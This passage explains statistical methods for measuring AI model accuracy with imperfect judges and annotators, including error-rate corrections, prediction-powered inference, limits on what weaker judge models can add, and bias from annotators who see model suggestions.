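| Model that always gives the favourite | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Model that always gives the oracle label | 88% | 83% | 100% |

Averaging corrects the first model's score from 100% to 88%, but the perfect model still comes second, because a score based only on the experts' beliefs can't give a model credit for being more accurate than they are. When the perfect model correctly rejects the experts' favourite answer, it gets only 5% or 40% of a mark, which is the probability the experts gave to its answer.

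The probabilities may also be wrong, because a majority of dermatologists can favour a mistaken diagnosis, as often happened in the skin cancer study by Hekler and colleagues.

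## Can other models do the judging?

Experts who can determine the correct answer are scarce, so developers often use another AI model, called a judge model, to grade answers. If a question has fixed options, the judge can choose one and mark as correct every answer that matches its choice.

This goes wrong when the judge is less accurate than the models it marks. Suppose a judge classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly in a two-class task. Three models are right on those 80 and on 5, 10 and 20 of the others, respectively. Their oracle accuracies are 85%, 90% and 100%, but they match the judge on 95, 90 and 80 photographs, so the judge ranks them in reverse. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens in two-class tasks when every model is right wherever the judge is. They also used the answers of Llama 3 70B,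 which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to rank the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The order changed a great deal. Llama 3 70B was one of the ten and scored 100%, because it was marked against its own answers.

A developer can use some trusted labels to correct for a judge's mistakes. Trusted labels, such as biopsy results, are reliable enough to stand in for the oracle label.

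### Correcting the pass rate

Let *a* be the model's oracle accuracy. If the judge passes a share *s* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, its overall pass rate is

*r* = *as* + (1 − *a*)*f*

Solving for *a* gives

accuracy = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The earlier formula for wrong reference labels is the special case where *s* = 1 − *e* and *f* = *e*.

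Suppose the judge passes 95% of right answers (*s*) and 30% of wrong ones (*f*). If it passes 90% of a model's answers, the model's accuracy is 0.60 / 0.65, or about 92%. The table shows how this estimate changes with *s* and *f*.

| | *s* = 93% | *s* = 95% | *s* = 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 20% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| *f* = 30% | 95.2% | 92.3% | 89.6% |
| *f* = 40% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 87.7% |

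Raising *f* from 20% to 40% lowers the middle estimate by only 2.4 points, while raising *s* by four points lowers it by more than five. *s* has the larger effect because it applies to right answers, and most of the model's answers are right. For a superhuman model, *s* is also harder to measure, because the judge may reject right answers that neither it nor the people checking it recognise as right.

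Both rates have to come from trusted labels on this particular model's answers. A judge that shares many mistakes with one model will pass more of that model's wrong answers than another model's.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out how precise the corrected estimate is. With *M* answers marked by the judge, *n*₁ right answers used to measure *s* and *n*₀ wrong answers used to measure *f*, its variance is about

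[*r*(1 − *r*)/*M* + *a*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *a*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀] / (*s* − *f*)²

Only the first term shrinks as the judge marks more answers. Suppose the judge in the example marks 10,000 answers and experts check 200 others, of which about 185 are right and 15 wrong. The 95% margin for the corrected estimate is about 5.3 points either way. If the developer ignores the judge and just counts how many of the 200 answers are right, the margin is 3.7 points. Using the judge widens the margin because the correction uses the expert labels only to measure *s* and *f*, and doesn't use the number of right answers among the 200.

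Choi and colleagues found that using a model as a judge rarely reduced the number of trusted labels needed. They had eight language models mark one another's answers on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, the second of which includes images. Of the 56 pairs of model and judge on each test, only 6 on MMLU-Pro and none on MMMU-Pro needed fewer trusted labels than simple counting. Even this comparison favours the judges, because it assumes unlimited judge marks and the best possible mix of right and wrong answers, and ignores the effort of finding that mix.

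A judge that is right most of the time can still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, but using it would have taken four times as many trusted labels as counting. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a judge that passed every answer would have been nearly as accurate. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 marked the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, and cut the number of trusted labels needed by about 30%.

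Choi and colleagues had more success with a method that doesn't use a judge. They asked each model how confident it was in each answer, grouped the answers by confidence, and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 trusted labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample, so the method was about as precise as a random sample of 250 labels. The models were mostly overconfident, but that doesn't bias the estimate, because the confidence figures are used only to group the answers.

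### Many cheap marks and a few trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, combines a judge's marks with trusted labels without estimating *s* and *f* separately. The developer has the judge mark a large number of answers, then draws a small random sample for experts and the judge to mark separately. The difference between the two on the small sample corrects the judge's pass rate on the large one:

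accuracy ≈ judge's pass rate on the large sample + (share right − judge's pass rate) on the small sample

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers, and the small sample of 200 comes out as follows.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 176 | 9 | 185 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 181 | 19 | 200 |

The experts find 92.5% of the 200 answers right, and the judge passes 90.5%. The correction is therefore two points, and the estimate is 90% + 2% = 92%.

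The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is bad, because any error in the judge's average mark appears in both samples and cancels. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. In this example the 95% margin is about 3.7 points, the same as for the 200 trusted labels alone, so the 10,000 judge marks have not improved the precision.

A later version does better by giving the judge less weight. It averages the estimate above with the plain count from the small sample:

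estimate = λ × (prediction-powered estimate) + (1 − λ) × (share right in the small sample)

The best λ depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the trusted labels. Here it is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of about 92.3% and reduces the margin to 3.0 points. Getting that margin without a judge would take about 300 trusted labels. With the best λ, the judge never makes the estimate less precise. But a developer has to estimate λ from the same small sample, which adds some error when there are few labels.

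### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The 10,000 extra marks make 200 trusted labels as precise as 300, which is a modest gain. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the model is at least as accurate as its judge, no amount of judging can more than double the value of the trusted labels. The developer therefore still needs at least half as many trusted labels as they would without the judge.

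The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Both the experts and the judge mark each answer as simply right or wrong.
- The answers that experts check are a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, and uses only the marks, not the content of the questions.
- The judge's marks match the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

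When a task has two classes and the judge grades the model's answers against its own, the last condition means the judge is no more accurate than the model.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that, with unlimited judge marks, the best unbiased method multiplies the value of each trusted label by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the trusted labels. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit, so no cleverer formula can beat it under these assumptions. In the example above ρ² is one third, which gives a factor of 1.5.

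The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. To see why, suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and 50 wrong, and the judge makes 50 mistakes in marking them. If the judge passes *x* of the wrong answers, it correctly fails the other 50 − *x*. Its remaining 50 − *x* mistakes must be right answers that it failed, so half of the answers it fails are right. If the judge makes more than 50 mistakes, most of the answers it fails are right.

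This limits ρ². The judge divides the answers into those it passes and those it fails. In a group with *R* right and *W* wrong answers, the remaining uncertainty is *RW*/(*R* + *W*), which is at least *W*/2 if *R* is at least as large as *W*. That condition holds for the failed answers, as just shown, and therefore also for the passed ones, because the judge is right at least half the time overall. The remaining uncertainty across both groups is therefore at least 50/2 = 25. It was 950 × 50/1,000 = 47.5 before judging, so the judge removes less than half of it.

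The actual gain depends on which mistakes the judge makes. In each row of this table, the model is right on 950 of 1,000 answers, and the judge grades 950 of the 1,000 correctly.

| The judge's 50 mistakes | Answers it fails | Value of 200 trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 50 right answers | 100, half of them wrong | 380 |
| Fails 25 right answers and passes 25 wrong ones | 50, half of them wrong | 258 |
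| Passes all 50 wrong answers | none | 200 |

The judge agrees with the trusted labels on 95% of answers in all three rows, but it is useless in the last row. High agreement, a common argument for using a judge, guarantees very little when most answers are right.

A judge that is more accurate than the model can further reduce the number of trusted labels needed. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce that number by a factor of at most 2/ε. To cut the trusted labels to a tenth, the judge must therefore make no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the model. If the model is 99% accurate, the judge must mark at least 99.8% of the answers correctly.

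### The limit in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for several models on MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The gain was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers, the gain with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it.

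A judge can also give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities were more useful than its verdicts, but the gain was still below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more accurate than the judge. The gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge. These models are from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so it applies equally to newer ones.

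A judge can get around the limit when answers are much easier to check than to produce, because it can then mark them reliably without being able to answer the questions itself. A developer with enough data may also get around it by training a specialised judge. Neither approach helps much with skin photographs, where marking a diagnosis takes about the same skill as making one.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to any marker who makes mistakes, including people such as online workers. If a model is more accurate than the workers' majority vote, their labels are worth little compared with trusted ones. Suppose a skin cancer model is 95% accurate and a panel of dermatologists is 90% accurate. By the same calculation as in the table, even unlimited diagnoses from the panel could replace at most about 30% of the biopsies needed to measure the model's accuracy.

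### When the error rates are uncertain

The correction for *s* and *f* is unreliable when there are few trusted labels, because a handful of wrong answers can give an implausible value for *f*. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the judge's error rates to a range instead of treating the measured values as exact. Their method has three steps:

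1. Use the trusted labels to calculate a range for each of the judge's error rates that has a 75% chance of containing the true value.
2. Calculate how likely all the observed marks and labels would be for each combination of model accuracy and judge error rates.
3. Choose the most likely combination in which both error rates are inside their ranges.

With the 200 answers in the earlier table, *s* would have to lie between roughly 93% and 96%, and *f* between roughly 20% and 50%. The range for *f* is much wider because it comes from only 15 wrong answers. More labels would narrow both ranges.

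Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, which is like having 10% more labels. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and treats each group separately had an error up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest when trusted labels were few.

However, the estimate can be biased. A 75% range misses the true error rate fairly often, and the estimate then can't equal the true value, however strongly the data support it. The method may still suit a developer who wants the smallest average estimation error. It is less suitable for certifying that a model is superhuman, since a bias of one percentage point could be larger than the model's lead over people.

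All of these methods treat the trusted labels as correct. Choi and colleagues include an extension to human verifiers who make mistakes, although they list noise in human labels among the problems their study doesn't fully model. Suppose a model is 98% accurate, and the people who check it accept 96% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. They will pass 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 20% = 94.5% of its answers. Prediction-powered inference will then converge on 94.5% as its estimate of the model's accuracy, because it corrects the judge's verdicts to match the people's.

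Applying the (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) correction to the people themselves recovers the 98%. But this requires knowing how often they reject right answers, and measuring that takes labels from a more reliable person or test. If neither exists, the developer has to assume the people's error rates or infer them from disagreement, which is risky when mistakes are shared.

### May a model replace an annotator?

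Developers without trusted labels often ask the easier question of whether a model can do an annotator's job as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this, which needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, measure how many of the remaining annotators the model agrees with, and how many the left-out annotator agrees with.
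3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's share, because people cost more than models, and test whether the model's share is significantly higher than what is left.
5. Repeat for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests.

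The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer to the other annotators on 15, the left-out annotator is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 80% and the annotator's is 85%. With no allowance the model doesn't win, but an allowance of 20 points lowers the annotator's share to 65%, which gives the model a statistically significant lead of 15 points. So a model can win this comparison even though it agrees with the other annotators slightly less than the person it would replace.

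Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets of text and images. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one wording of the instructions. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets where different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws several human labels per item, swaps one of them for the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group stays about as high. Models passed in about half of the real-data settings, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

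Passing either test shows that a model's labels agree with people's, not that they are correct. Calderon and colleagues assume that the true labels are unavailable and use the other annotators' answers instead. Suppose three annotators give identical labels to 100 items, and 20 of those labels are wrong. A perfect model agrees with them on 80 items, while they agree with each other on all 100. The perfect model therefore fails, even with an allowance of 20 points, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators passes.

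If the annotators' mistakes are random instead, a superhuman model will tend to pass, because it agrees with each person more often than they agree with one another. The test can't distinguish such a model from one that has learned people's shared mistakes. The test can still be useful to someone who wants more labels of the kind people already give. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version that would measure how close a model is to a single expert.

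### Labels made with the model's help

Many developers compromise by having a model propose labels and people review them. The resulting labels look like human ones, but they may be biased towards the model that proposed them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each quote contained. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, and others saw none.

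The researchers then scored each model's suggestions against labels from people who had worked alone and against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. The table gives the F1 scores.

| | People worked alone | People saw the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, average of 20 themes | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, "trust, rapport and relationships" | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, average of 20 themes | 0.44 | 0.79 |

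GPT-4's answers were the same in both columns, so the whole increase comes from the change in the reference labels. The rise from 0.28 to 0.82 is one of the largest, and chance may have exaggerated it, because the unassisted workers found that theme in only 10 of the 200 quotes. But the average also rose by 0.32.

The suggestions might have improved people's labels. The task is too subjective to rule that out, since two careful readers can disagree about whether a quote concerns trust. But the workers who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so there is no sign that they understood the task better, although they said they did. They weren't faster either. Workers still adopted the suggestions when told that AI had made them.

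Showing annotators a model's suggestions can also cause a test based on human disagreement to falsely certify the model as superhuman. Suppose five annotators and a model are each 80% accurate on a two-class task and make independent errors. The model matches the annotators' majority vote on 76.5% of items, well below the empirical cap of 82.5%, so it is not certified. Now suppose each annotator accepts the model's suggestion on a random half of the items and works independently on the rest.

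| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotator's oracle accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Model's oracle accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 76% |
| Empirical cap on the average annotator | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| Model's agreement with the vote | 76.5% | 93.0% |

The annotators agree with one another more often, which raises the cap by about five points, but the model's agreement with the vote rises by more than 16. With enough items, the model gets a certificate even though it is exactly as accurate as the average annotator. The theoretical cap of 89.9% doesn't prevent this, nor does the cap of 88% that needs no assumption about the annotators' errors. To avoid the problem, annotators have to label the test items before they see any model's answers.
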